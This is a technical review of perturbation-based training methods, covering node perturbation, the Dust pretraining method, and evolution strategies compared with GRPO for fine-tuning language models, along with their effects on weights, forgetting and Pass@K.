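Weight noise did much worse when each trial covered only a small part of the task. Züge and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on MNIST, giving it one error value per batch of images. Weight perturbation reached about 69% accuracy with one image per batch and 92% with 1,000. As in the three-weight example, changes to weights that don't matter for one input damage the answers to others.

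More training can recover most of the lost accuracy. In *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, Inoue (2026) reports that weight perturbation reached about 96.8% in a network of the same size after 450,000 updates on batches of 4,000 images, or 30,000 passes through the training data. After ten passes, backpropagation had reached 97.4% and weight perturbation 90.2%. In a network with five hidden layers, weight perturbation had reached only 73.1% after ten passes.

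Node perturbation has its own problems in deeper networks. *On the Stability and Scalability of Node Perturbation Learning* shows that in linear networks with one hidden layer, the size of that layer has very little effect on learning time. But if the network can't reproduce its targets exactly, the random changes accumulate until the weights become very large and learning breaks down. Limiting the size of the weights prevents this but biases the updates. Correlated inputs are another problem. *Effective Learning with Node Perturbation in Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) reports that removing the correlations sped up learning by orders of magnitude and in some settings brought performance close to backpropagation's.

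### Dust: separate noise for every token

These networks are tiny compared with a language model. In October 2026, Dahal, Mandal and colleagues at Q Labs, a small research laboratory, published *Dust*, which applies node perturbation to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Dust is a method for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large collection of text.

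A transformer processes many tokens in parallel and multiplies each one's signals by the same weight matrices. For a token with input x, a layer with weights W computes Wx. Dust adds noise sξ to this output and draws a different ξ for every token. Since

Wx + sξ = (W + sξxᵀ/‖x‖²) x,

the result is the same as if each token had passed through its own slightly altered weights. ES has to run the network separately for each perturbed copy, whereas Dust tests thousands of perturbations in one forward pass. Dahal and colleagues call the tokens a "virtual population".

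The learner then compares the model's prediction errors with and without the noise. The reward for one token's noise is the reduction in error at that token plus the reductions at later tokens, which count for less the further away they are. Averaging reward times noise over repeated draws estimates how the layer's output should change. Dust multiplies this estimate by the layer's input to get the weight update, as ordinary node perturbation does.

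Dust perturbs different types of layer separately, because if noise entered every layer at once, it would be hard to tell which perturbation had reduced the error. For noise inside attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, Dust computes the reward from the resulting change in attention's output and from the estimate it already has of how that output should change. This uses more knowledge of the network than plain node perturbation does.

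Dust also gets far more feedback than REINFORCE does in a typical reinforcement learning problem. In pretraining, every token has its own prediction error, so the learner can evaluate thousands of perturbations separately. If the model received only one reward for a whole answer, the noise on all its tokens would share that reward, and the virtual population would lose most of its value.

The largest model had 243 million weights, about 120 times as many as the smallest, yet it reached a lower error at most population sizes. This is further evidence that the number of weights doesn't determine how hard a search is. As the population grew, Dust's gradient estimates aligned better with those of backpropagation. The alignment remained good at every scale Dahal and colleagues tested, up to 1 billion tokens.

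They estimate by extrapolation that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as EGGROLL, a version of ES for very large networks, when training on a million tokens or more. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *不用反向传播，也能预训练Transformer，Jeff Dean投的这家公司出成果了* (2026), reports that, in a direct comparison, Dust with 64 noise samples did better than EGGROLL with 16,384 population members, a 256-fold difference. It adds that the pretraining runs used at most 20 million tokens, and that some of the results in which Dust beat backpropagation also come from fitted curves.

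Dust needs far more computation than backpropagation, and that amount would have to fall by several orders of magnitude before Dust could replace it. According to 机器之心, an outside group, SOTAAZ Lab, largely reproduced the results for one pass through the data with plain gradient steps, where Dust and backpropagation performed similarly. With a better optimiser or several passes, backpropagation performed clearly better and used much less computation.

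Q Labs' own figures comparing Dust with backpropagation also depend on the optimiser. Its *Noise* (2026) is a public contest to pretrain a model of 37.7 million weights on 10 million tokens without backpropagation. Dust matched backpropagation when both took plain gradient steps. With AdamW, a variant of Adam, Dust reached a prediction error of 4.167 in 1.76 hours, while backpropagation with Adam reached an error of 3.769.

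Within ten days, contestants had cut the time to reach an error of 4.2 from 1.76 hours to 1.6 seconds, and the lowest error had fallen to 3.676. Backpropagation still did better with the same optimiser. One of the biggest advances replaced Dust's random draws with a Hadamard cycle, a fixed series of plus-and-minus patterns that lets contestants separate the effects of different units. Another measured credit once at the top of the network and passed it down to every layer. Q Labs cautions that most of the records are refinements tuned to this one setting. Even so, much of the progress came from measuring more systematically and making more use of the network's structure, rather than from drawing more random noise.

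### How much of the network each method uses

The MNIST network of Züge and colleagues has 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. The table gives the number of separate effects on the reward that each method would have to estimate by trial and error for one image. The counts exclude bias terms.

| Method | Effects to estimate | Knowledge of the network |
|---|---|---|
| ES | 79,400, one per weight | None |
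| Node perturbation | 110, one per unit | The activations arriving at each unit |
| REINFORCE | 10, one per output | Every derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights |

REINFORCE has the fewest effects to estimate, but it needs a network with useful derivatives throughout. If every hidden unit jumped from 0 to 1 at its threshold, backpropagation would give a zero gradient for all 78,400 weights between the inputs and the hidden units. Node perturbation could still train those weights if the learner could add noise to each unit and record its inputs. ES would only need to set the weights and observe the return.

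## Language models on arithmetic puzzles: thirty perturbations of billions of weights

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so each answer is an episode with hundreds or thousands of actions. On tasks with a checkable result, the model often gets a single reward at the end. In the Countdown puzzle, for example, it has to combine a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Given 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, it earns the reward for 3 × 7 + 25 but gets no separate feedback on the reasoning that led there.

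In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained language models with billions of weights using ES, with only 30 perturbations per update, and got better results than with the reinforcement learning methods they compared it to. Long episodes with a late reward favour ES, but having so many weights should have heavily favoured REINFORCE.

### GRPO and REINFORCE

One of those methods was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a standard choice for such tasks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which later used it for its reasoning model R1. The model samples K answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a reward. The advantage of answer i is

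Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the K rewards) / (standard deviation of the K rewards).

Every token in the answer shares this advantage. In its simplest form, the gradient estimate is

(1/K) Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇log π(token t of answer i),

which is REINFORCE with tokens as actions. GRPO adds a particular baseline, a normalisation and a limit on how far each update can go.

GRPO uses the group's mean reward as its baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, instead learns a value function, usually with a second large network. A baseline shouldn't depend on the answer's own reward, and the group mean does, but this only shortens the expected update before normalisation. Rᵢ minus the group mean is exactly (K − 1)/K times the difference between Rᵢ and the mean reward of the other answers. With eight answers, the expected update is therefore 7/8 as long as it would be if the baseline excluded the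 answer's own reward, and it has the same direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it changes how much weight each prompt gets. If four of eight answers are right, the right ones get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one is right, it gets 2.65 and the others −0.38. Prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong therefore get more weight than they would in the gradient of average reward. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the prompt contributes nothing.

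The limit matters when the learner makes several updates with the same batch of answers. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. GRPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A),

where the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c. At the first update ρ is 1 and its gradient is ∇log π, so the formula gives the REINFORCE gradient. In later updates, clipping stops a token's probability from moving too far. With c = 0.2, a token that had probability 0.10 in a good answer gets no further push once it passes 0.12. In a bad answer, the push stops below 0.08. The standard version also divides each answer's sum by its number of tokens and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

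### The same normalisation in ES

Qiu and colleagues score each of N perturbed models and convert the scores with the same formula:

Zᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the N rewards) / (standard deviation of the N rewards).

The update is θ ← θ + (α/N) Σᵢ Zᵢ εᵢ. It has no factor of 1/σ because the normalisation has removed the scale of the rewards.

| | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner compares | K answers to one prompt, from the same weights | N perturbed models, each on a batch of prompts |
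| Normalised reward | (Rᵢ − mean)/standard deviation | (Rᵢ − mean)/standard deviation |
| What it multiplies | Σₜ ∇log π of the answer's tokens, by backpropagation | εᵢ, known from the draw |

The formulas match, but the rewards differ. In GRPO, Rᵢ is the reward for a single answer, while in ES it is an average over many prompts. This could matter for a weak model. Suppose the model solves each problem with probability 1% and gets no credit for a wrong answer. A group of eight answers then contains no success 92% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from that prompt. Even with 30 answers, this happens 74% of the time. If ES tests each perturbed model on 200 problems, the models' total scores will usually differ.

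### Results on Countdown

In the Countdown experiments, the perturbed models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so all differences between their answers to a prompt came from the weights. Qiu and colleagues trained four Qwen-2.5 and three Llama models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They used 200 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, and gave the reinforcement learning methods the same total number of evaluated answers as ES. Accuracy with ES was substantially higher than with PPO or GRPO. Qwen-2.5-3B, for example, reached 60.5% with ES and 32.5% with GRPO.

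The later version of the paper adds comparisons that use VERL, a widely used training library, and applies ES to other tasks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 53.0% on the MATH500 benchmark before further training. Three versions trained with ES on competition mathematics scored between 76.6% and 80.6%, and three published models trained with reinforcement learning scored between 78.0% and 80.6%. ES also raised Qwen-2.5-3B's Sudoku accuracy from 2.5% to 69.5%.

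In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found a much smaller gap on Countdown. They started from a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which already solved 20.5% of the test problems. GRPO raised this to 74.5%. ES reached 75.1% after 100 updates and 78.6% after 300.

Tuning may explain part of the disagreement. For most of their Countdown comparisons, Qiu and colleagues chose among four combinations of learning rate and drift penalty for each model they trained with PPO or GRPO, but used one ES setting for all seven models. Hoy and colleagues tuned both methods and switched off GRPO's drift penalty. The base model may also matter, since a model that already solves a fifth of the problems rarely produces a group of answers that are all wrong. Neither study varied these factors separately.

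A third comparison also suggests that the methods perform about equally well. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown with PPO, GRPO and ES. All three resulting models scored about 79% when each answered every problem 50 times and only its most common answer counted. There is good evidence that ES can match GRPO on this task, but much weaker evidence that it is generally better.

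### Why the number of weights predicted failure

Even a tie is surprising given the earlier theory. If each token counts as one number (p = 1), a 1,000-token answer puts the crossover between the two kinds of noise at 1,000 weights under the rule d = pT, or at a million under d = pT². A model with 7 billion weights has 7,000 times the larger number.

Token sampling also adds less noise to REINFORCE than the length of an answer suggests, because only the uncertain tokens contribute much. When a model is 99% sure of the next token, the score with respect to the logits is usually close to zero. With two possible tokens, its mean squared norm is about 0.02, compared with 0.5 when both are equally likely.

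The accuracy of the ES gradient looks worse still. By the formula √(n/(n + d)), 30 perturbations of 7 billion weights give a correlation with the true gradient of about 0.0065%, compared with 3.9% in Zhang and colleagues' digit experiments. The guarantee in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* doesn't cover this case, because it requires the typical length of a perturbation, σ√d, to become small. With σ = 0.001, that length is about 84.

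Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *HYPER-ES* that, unless the population is enormous, every random perturbation becomes nearly perpendicular to the gradient as the number of weights grows. They conclude that ES is "highly ineffective" when applied directly to billions of weights. In their alternative, a few short GRPO runs supply useful directions, and ES searches only for the best way to combine them. For a model with 0.5 billion weights, this reduces the search to 960 numbers. Their method beat GRPO by about 1% with 10% fewer gradient updates.

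Their geometry is correct, but it doesn't prove that the search must fail. Zhang and colleagues' digit network also learned from updates that were almost entirely noise, because most of the noise hardly affected its answers.

### Few directions with curvature

Earlier work suggested that fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a particular task, involves few important directions. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) showed that searching only a low-dimensional space can work about as well as adjusting all the weights. Gan and Isola cite a more extreme result by Morris and colleagues (2026), in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks by changing only 13 parameters.

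Liang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ES in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-Tuning*. According to Gan and Isola, the paper shows that the reward has curvature in only a few directions and that a few directions account for most of the improvement. Hoy and colleagues cite it to help explain why small populations suffice.

If the objective curves noticeably along only a hundred of 7 billion directions, the effective dimension introduced earlier is at most about a hundred, so a population of 30 is not hopelessly small.

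### Many useful solutions near the pretrained weights

Gan and Isola offer a different explanation. They measured how often a random perturbation improves a pretrained model, using the same σ of 0.001 as Qiu and colleagues. For a margin m, their "solution density" is the probability that the perturbed model scores at least m higher than the original. In Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, this probability rose steadily with size. They call the surroundings of a large pretrained model a thicket, whereas finding an improvement near a small or untrained model is like looking for a needle in a haystack.

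Of 500 perturbations tested on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry, those that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others. This specialisation increased with model size.

Gan and Isola tested how far random guessing could go with RandOpt, a method that makes no updates. RandOpt draws thousands of perturbations, scores them on training problems, keeps the best 50, and answers each new problem by a vote among those 50 models. With the same training computation, it matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES in most of their tests. On Countdown, a run with 2,000 perturbations on 200 processors took 3.2 minutes and reached 70% accuracy.

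Part of this success comes from voting. RandOpt needs 50 answers to every question, while some of the PPO and GRPO results use only one, and RandOpt did substantially worse when it kept only the best model. Part also comes from formatting. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0% of the questions became correct because the answer was in the required format, and 12.3% because the solution itself was right. GRPO's gains were a similar mixture.

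A small experiment suggests how thickets arise. Gan and Isola trained a network to continue curves and then tested 1,000 perturbations of it on a straight line. After training on many types of curve, some perturbations continued the line much better than the original network did. Without training, the perturbations made almost no difference. After training on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect.

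A high density of good solutions doesn't guarantee that a learner can identify them. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař compared ways of choosing perturbations of Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown. Searching a few fixed directions did better than choosing among unrestricted perturbations in two of four tests and worse in the other two.

If large models have so many good neighbours, ES might succeed simply because some of its 30 perturbed models are better than the original. The update would then work much like selection, moving the weights towards those models.

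### When every perturbed model is worse

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, written by a group that includes several of the researchers behind the original Countdown results, tests this idea. It compares each set of weights, the parent, with the 30 perturbed models around it. Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on Countdown and a small version of Sudoku for 500 updates, with σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. Every model answered the same 800 problems at every update, which kept chance differences small.

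At the start of training, a significant share of the perturbed models outperformed their parent. Partway through, this share fell to zero, yet the parent kept improving. The same thing happened with another language model, OLMo 2 7B, and with a network of 60,000 weights trained from scratch to recognise digits. The pattern was less pronounced when the models answered fewer problems per update.

To find out why, the researchers took copies of the model from different stages of training and tested 300 perturbations of each at several sizes. Around the original model, larger perturbations spread the scores out but hardly changed their average, which is the situation Gan and Isola describe. After 100 updates, larger perturbations clearly lowered the average. After 500 updates on Sudoku, scores at σ = 0.001 were several standard deviations below the parent's.

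Every model perturbed at a large σ was worse than the parent, but directions that did comparatively well there also tended to do well at a small σ. One reason is that random perturbations of billions of weights have almost the same length. For 7 billion weights, the lengths typically differ by less than one part in 100,000. If the reward falls with distance from the parent, all the models therefore lose about the same amount. Subtracting their mean score removes this shared loss and leaves the differences between directions.

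Smaller perturbations produced more models that beat the parent, but training with them made much less progress. Even with greedy decoding, a tiny change in the weights can flip a few answers, so the reward is jagged at small scales. These jumps obscure the slope unless the perturbation is large enough.

### The signal and noise in one update

A short calculation gives the size of the useful and useless parts of an update. Suppose first that the reward is linear near the current weights, with gradient g, and let ĝ be the direction of the gradient, scaled to length 1. Split each perturbation into a part along ĝ and a part perpendicular to it:

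εᵢ = uᵢĝ + εᵢ⊥.

The number uᵢ is standard normal. Only this part affects the reward, which changes by σ‖g‖uᵢ. The mean change is zero and its standard deviation is σ‖g‖. Ignoring the small error from estimating these two numbers with a finite population, the normalised reward Zᵢ is simply uᵢ. Putting this into the update gives

Δθ = (α/N) Σᵢ uᵢ² ĝ + (α/N) Σᵢ uᵢ εᵢ⊥.

The first sum is the signal. Because uᵢ² averages 1, the sum has expected length α for any number of weights and any population size.

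The second sum is the noise. Each term uᵢεᵢ⊥ has mean zero and a mean squared length of d − 1. The terms are independent, so the sum of N of them has a mean squared length of N(d − 1). Multiplying by (α/N)² and taking the square root gives a typical length of

**α√((d − 1)/N).**

For d = 7 billion weights and N = 30 perturbations, the noise is about 15,000 times as long as the signal. With α = 0.0005, each update moves the weights by 0.0005 along the gradient and by about 7.6 perpendicular to it.

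### Why the model still improves

Noise lowers the expected reward only where the reward curves downwards. If tr(Q) is the sum of these curvatures over all d directions, random noise with variance s² in each direction lowers the expected reward by s² tr(Q)/2.

For a perturbed model, s is σ, so the expected loss is σ² tr(Q)/2. For the update, averaging over the population reduces s to α/√N, and the loss is α² tr(Q)/(2N). Dividing one by the other gives

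(loss from the update's noise) / (average loss of a perturbed model) = α²/(Nσ²).

With the settings of the experiments, this is 1/120. If the perturbed models score 12 percentage points below their parent on average, the noise in the update costs only 0.1 points. The parent improves if the signal gains more than that. **The perturbed models can all be worse because each carries its noise at full size, while averaging and a small step shrink the noise in the update.**

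The same calculation limits the step size. Doubling α doubles the gain from the signal but quadruples the harm from the noise. A larger population reduces that harm, but once the harm is small, enlarging the population further helps little. In the Sudoku experiments, the average improvement per update rose with population size and levelled off at a population of about 30, although the updates kept getting shorter in larger populations.

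The paradox also suggests a minimum for the number of directions in which the reward curves. The effective number of curved directions can be defined as (tr(Q))²/tr(Q²), which is 100 if the reward curves equally in 100 directions and not at all in the rest. Under the quadratic model, the perturbed models can average k standard deviations below their parent only if this number is at least 2k². A gap of three standard deviations therefore requires at least 18 curved directions. This is compatible with Liang and colleagues' low-dimensional explanation, but it rules out a reward that curves in only two or three directions.

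### The best of thirty

The researchers also tested selection directly. At each update they took the best of the 30 perturbations, shrank it to the length of an average ES update, and moved the parent in that direction. The model improved over 500 updates, but clearly less than with ordinary ES.

The linear model accounts for the difference. The largest of 30 standard normal numbers averages about 2.04, so the best perturbation points somewhat further along the gradient than a typical one. After shrinking, its expected signal is 2.04α/√30, or about 0.37α. The ES update has a signal of α and almost the same noise. ES does better because it uses all 30 results, including the worst, to decide which directions to move toward and which to move away from.

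Even this version of selection relies on scaling down the best perturbation. Once every perturbed model scores below its parent, moving all the way to the best one would lower the reward, and a method that accepts only improvements would stop. ES therefore succeeds at this stage by estimating a direction, as the score-function formula describes. Perturbed models that beat the parent may still help early in training, when there are many of them.

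### The cost of many perturbations

Qiu and colleagues avoid storing 30 copies of the model by saving only the random seeds. The program perturbs the weights in place, runs the model, then regenerates the same noise and subtracts it to restore the weights. But each perturbed model still has to run separately, and processors are much more efficient when many inputs share the same weights.

EGGROLL, the method introduced in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, solves this with simpler noise. Instead of a separate random number for every entry of a weight matrix W, it can draw two random vectors a and b and use their product, abᵀ, as the perturbation. For an input x,

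(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(b·x).

All the perturbed models can share the compute-heavy multiplication by W, and each then adds its own correction, which takes little compute. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a perturbation takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. With large populations, EGGROLL trained models with billions of weights about a hundred times as fast as ordinary ES, and it reached up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training.

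Each such perturbation has rank one, so it changes the layer's output in only one direction. The update can change the output in many directions because it sums many perturbations. Rank-one noise isn't Gaussian and its score has no simple formula, so EGGROLL uses the Gaussian formula as an approximation. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) show in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that this still gives the exact gradient on average when the reward is quadratic. If the reward is nearly linear, rank-one noise adds only 0.098% to the variance of ordinary ES for matrices of width 4,096.

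Perturbations that take less compute allow much larger populations. The largest in the EGGROLL experiments had 1,048,576 members, compared with at most 1,440 in OpenAI's study. The EGGROLL researchers used such populations to pretrain a small language model that computes entirely with integers, a kind of model that backpropagation can't easily train. EGGROLL was also competitive with GRPO at fine-tuning existing models on reasoning tasks.

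EGGROLL tests each direction twice, once forwards and once backwards. Kaya and Hashemi replace the second test with a baseline from the other members of the population, so the same computing time covers more directions. On models with up to 14 billion weights, this gave significantly better results in 11 of 14 comparisons and significantly worse results in none.

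## What each method changes in the weights and in the range of answers

The Countdown comparisons measured how well each trained model solved the puzzles, but two models with the same score can have very different weights, retain different amounts of their earlier abilities, and produce different ranges of answers.

### Similar accuracy, very different weights

Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion weights, with ES and with GRPO on Countdown and three other tasks, using 200 training problems per task. The two methods reached similar accuracy on all four tasks.

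| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

ES used about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO for 100 updates and 11 times as much for 300, so the table doesn't show which method is more efficient.

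Next, they trained one model on all four tasks in turn, with 100 ES updates per task, and did the same with GRPO. After each task, they measured how far the weights had moved from their original values. ES had moved them 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO had.

GRPO also left most weights almost unchanged. About 88% of its changes were no larger than 0.00001, compared with 2 to 4% for ES. Part of this contrast comes from scale, since GRPO's typical (root-mean-square) change after the first task was about 0.000016. But if changes with that root-mean-square size had been normally distributed, only about 47% would have been within the 0.00001 threshold, so GRPO's changes were concentrated in relatively few weights. The stable rank, which doesn't depend on scale, roughly measures how many independent directions a layer's change uses. It averaged between 60 and 103 for GRPO and about 1,100 for ES.

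The two methods also moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of around 0.0001 between their changes.

Despite these differences, no region of poor performance separates the two solutions. Hoy and colleagues mixed the final weights of the two models in proportions of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25. Accuracy stayed close to or above a linear interpolation between the two models' accuracies, although a mixture of two networks can perform far worse than either.

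### A random walk where the reward gives no direction

Hoy and colleagues explain all of this by splitting the weight change under ES into a small part that improves performance on the task and a remainder that is a random walk in directions the reward doesn't constrain.

The noise in a single update has a typical length of about α√(d/N), as calculated earlier. The noise in different updates is independent, so on average the squared lengths add up. After T updates (T here counts updates, not actions), this gives

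**expected squared distance = α²Td/N.**

With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and N = 30, this is 7,500, and its square root is about 87. The measured distance was 87.28. The formula also fits the later stages, here with the exact number of weights:

| After training on | ES updates so far | Predicted ES distance | Measured ES distance | Measured GRPO distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
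| Mathematics | 200 | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| Reading questions | 400 | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The prediction uses no information about the tasks. In a longer run of 500 updates on one task, the squared distance grew 3.6% more slowly than predicted for Qwen and 2.4% faster for Llama-3.2-3B. The main exceptions were the weights of the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, but these are a tiny share of all weights.

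The useful part is far shorter. The expected movement in one ES update is at most α, so 100 updates add at most 0.075, less than a thousandth of the total distance. Even if this part pointed in exactly the same direction as GRPO's change, the cosine between the two methods' changes would be only about 0.0009. The measured value of around 0.0001 is therefore unsurprising, though it is still several times what two random directions would typically give.

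The split also explains why the mixtures work. Most of the difference between the two models is ES's random walk, so moving from the ES model to the GRPO model mainly removes that walk, which hardly affects performance on the trained tasks.

In the three-weight example, ES moved the third weight in the same kind of walk, although that weight couldn't affect the action. During ES training on Countdown, nearly every direction in the language model's weights behaves like that third weight.

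In ES, normalising the rewards keeps the weights moving even when there is little left to learn. If the rewards of the 30 perturbed models differ only by chance, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges those differences, and the update is just as large as before. In GRPO, a group of answers with equal rewards contributes nothing to the update. GRPO's distance from the original weights levelled off within about 50 updates, but its learning rate also shrank during training, while the ES learning rate stayed fixed.

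### The dispute over forgetting

In the three-weight example, the change to the third weight did no harm until the agent observed an input that used it. For a language model, such inputs come from tasks other than the one it is being trained on. Losing ability on these tasks is called forgetting.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown with ES and with GRPO. During training they also tested it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. With ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy remained stable. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the size and density of ES's weight changes, which after 500 updates were about a thousand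 times as large as GRPO's. They acknowledge that a single test can't fully measure what a model has lost.

A random walk would produce this continued decline, since the walk doesn't stop when the model has learned the task. But the results of Hoy and colleagues on two general tests show that distance alone doesn't determine the harm. The tests are MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and IFEval, which covers the ability to follow instructions.

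| Test | Before training | After four tasks with ES | After four tasks with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| IFEval | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

ES lost 3.7 points on MMLU, where GRPO gained 0.8, but it gained 2.2 points on IFEval, where GRPO lost 1.3.

ES also lost more of what it had learned earlier in the sequence. Averaged over three runs, its Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% just after Countdown training to 64.9% after the fourth task, while GRPO's rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, ES's accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3%, while GRPO's rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

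According to the formula, a larger population shortens the walk without changing the task, so varying the population size directly tests the random-walk explanation. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) ran this test with Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*. (Qiu, who led the original Countdown study, is a co-author.) Average accuracy on six other tasks changed by −5.2 points with 30 perturbations per update, −0.6 with 128 and +0.3 with 256. Countdown accuracy rose by between 45 and 49 points in all three cases. The result for 30 perturbations varied widely between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points.

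Schweighofer and colleagues reduced forgetting about as well with less compute by pulling the weights slightly back towards their original values after each update. The pull mostly removes noise, because later updates restore the movement that raises the reward but not a particular random displacement. With 30 perturbations, this reduced the average loss to about 1 point, but it also reduced the gain on Countdown by 1 to 1.5 points. The weights still ended more than ten times as far from the start as GRPO's, so a large distance doesn't by itself cause much forgetting.

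They also found that lost abilities can return. HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8% in the first 300 updates and was back at its original level by the end of training. The distance from the original weights grew throughout, so a return to those weights can't explain the recovery. GRPO can also cause forgetting. In training on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, GRPO lost considerable accuracy on other tasks, mainly on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while ES showed no pronounced average loss.

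In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the earlier findings to Abdi and colleagues' model overfitting its small training set. Their own models, trained on much larger sets, generally kept their performance on other tasks, even though ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did.

Overfitting may have contributed, but it can't easily explain why the forgetting almost disappeared with larger populations, since Schweighofer and colleagues used the same 200 training problems throughout. Ba and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.00025, a third of Hoy and colleagues' value, which shortens the random walk in proportion.

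The comparison also depends on the measure, because ES did better than GRPO only when the models had many tries at each problem. With one try at each problem on five tasks outside the training set, Ba and colleagues' ES models changed by an average of 0.0, +1.4 and −0.5 points, while the GRPO models gained 0.7, 2.3 and 0.9 points.

### Whether a few large changes carry the gain

Ba and colleagues also tested which of ES's weight changes mattered. They restored the original value of every weight that had moved by no more than a chosen threshold, then measured accuracy again. At a threshold of 0.001, this undid 78 to 79% of the changes in the three models trained on GSM8K. Accuracy fell by 0.35 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had gained 3.1, and by 0.13 points in Llama-3.2-3B, which had gained 4.0. They conclude that a small subset of larger changes accounts for the gain.

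But a random walk would give a similar result even if the useful movement were spread evenly over all the weights. Each weight's total change would then be a large random part plus a tiny useful part. If the random parts are normally distributed, the share of the useful movement that survives the reset equals the share of the squared distance that survives. In these models about 70% of the squared distance survived, because the reset kept the largest changes. So most of the useful movement would have survived too, and the reset also removed some of the noise.

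Raising the threshold to 0.0015 undid about 93% of the changes and left about 40% of the squared distance. Llama-3.2-3B then lost 3.3 of the 4.0 points it had gained, and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.3 of its 3.1. The third model, Qwen2.5-7B, can't be used to decide the question because ES had slightly lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, and undoing the changes moved that accuracy back towards the original score. The test shows that most individual changes are dispensable, but it doesn't show that the gain depends on a special set of weights.

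### One try and many tries

All the accuracies so far give the model one try per problem. Where a computer can check the answers, for example by running tests on a program, a user can instead draw many answers and keep one that passes. The usual measure for this is Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its Pass@K for that problem is

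1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

Pass@1 and Pass@K can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 60% and another with probability 10%. Its average Pass@1 is 35% and average Pass@32 is about 98%. If training raises the first probability to 100% and lowers the second to 0%, Pass@1 rises to 50%, but Pass@32 falls to 50%.

Ba and colleagues compared the two measures after training with ES and GRPO. Both methods used about the same amount of computation, with 32 perturbations per ES update and 8 answers per prompt for GRPO. The researchers trained the first three models in the table on GSM8K and tested them in six areas, including mathematics, science and programming. They trained the fourth on harder mathematics and gave it four mathematics tests. The figures are average percentages.

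| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, ES | Pass@32 before | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO had the higher Pass@1 for every model, and ES had the higher Pass@32. In 15 of the 18 comparisons after GSM8K training, GRPO's Pass@16 and Pass@32 were both below those of the original model. However, the differences are mostly small, and GRPO improved both measures on the harder mathematics. The GRPO model in the last row had been released previously and was not trained for this comparison.

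Using the methods one after the other sometimes combines their strengths. On the harder mathematics, using ES for the first half of the updates and GRPO for the second half gave a Pass@1 of 52.3% and a Pass@32 of 79.2%. With Llama-3.2-3B, the same order gave a Pass@32 of 76.5%, which was worse than before training.

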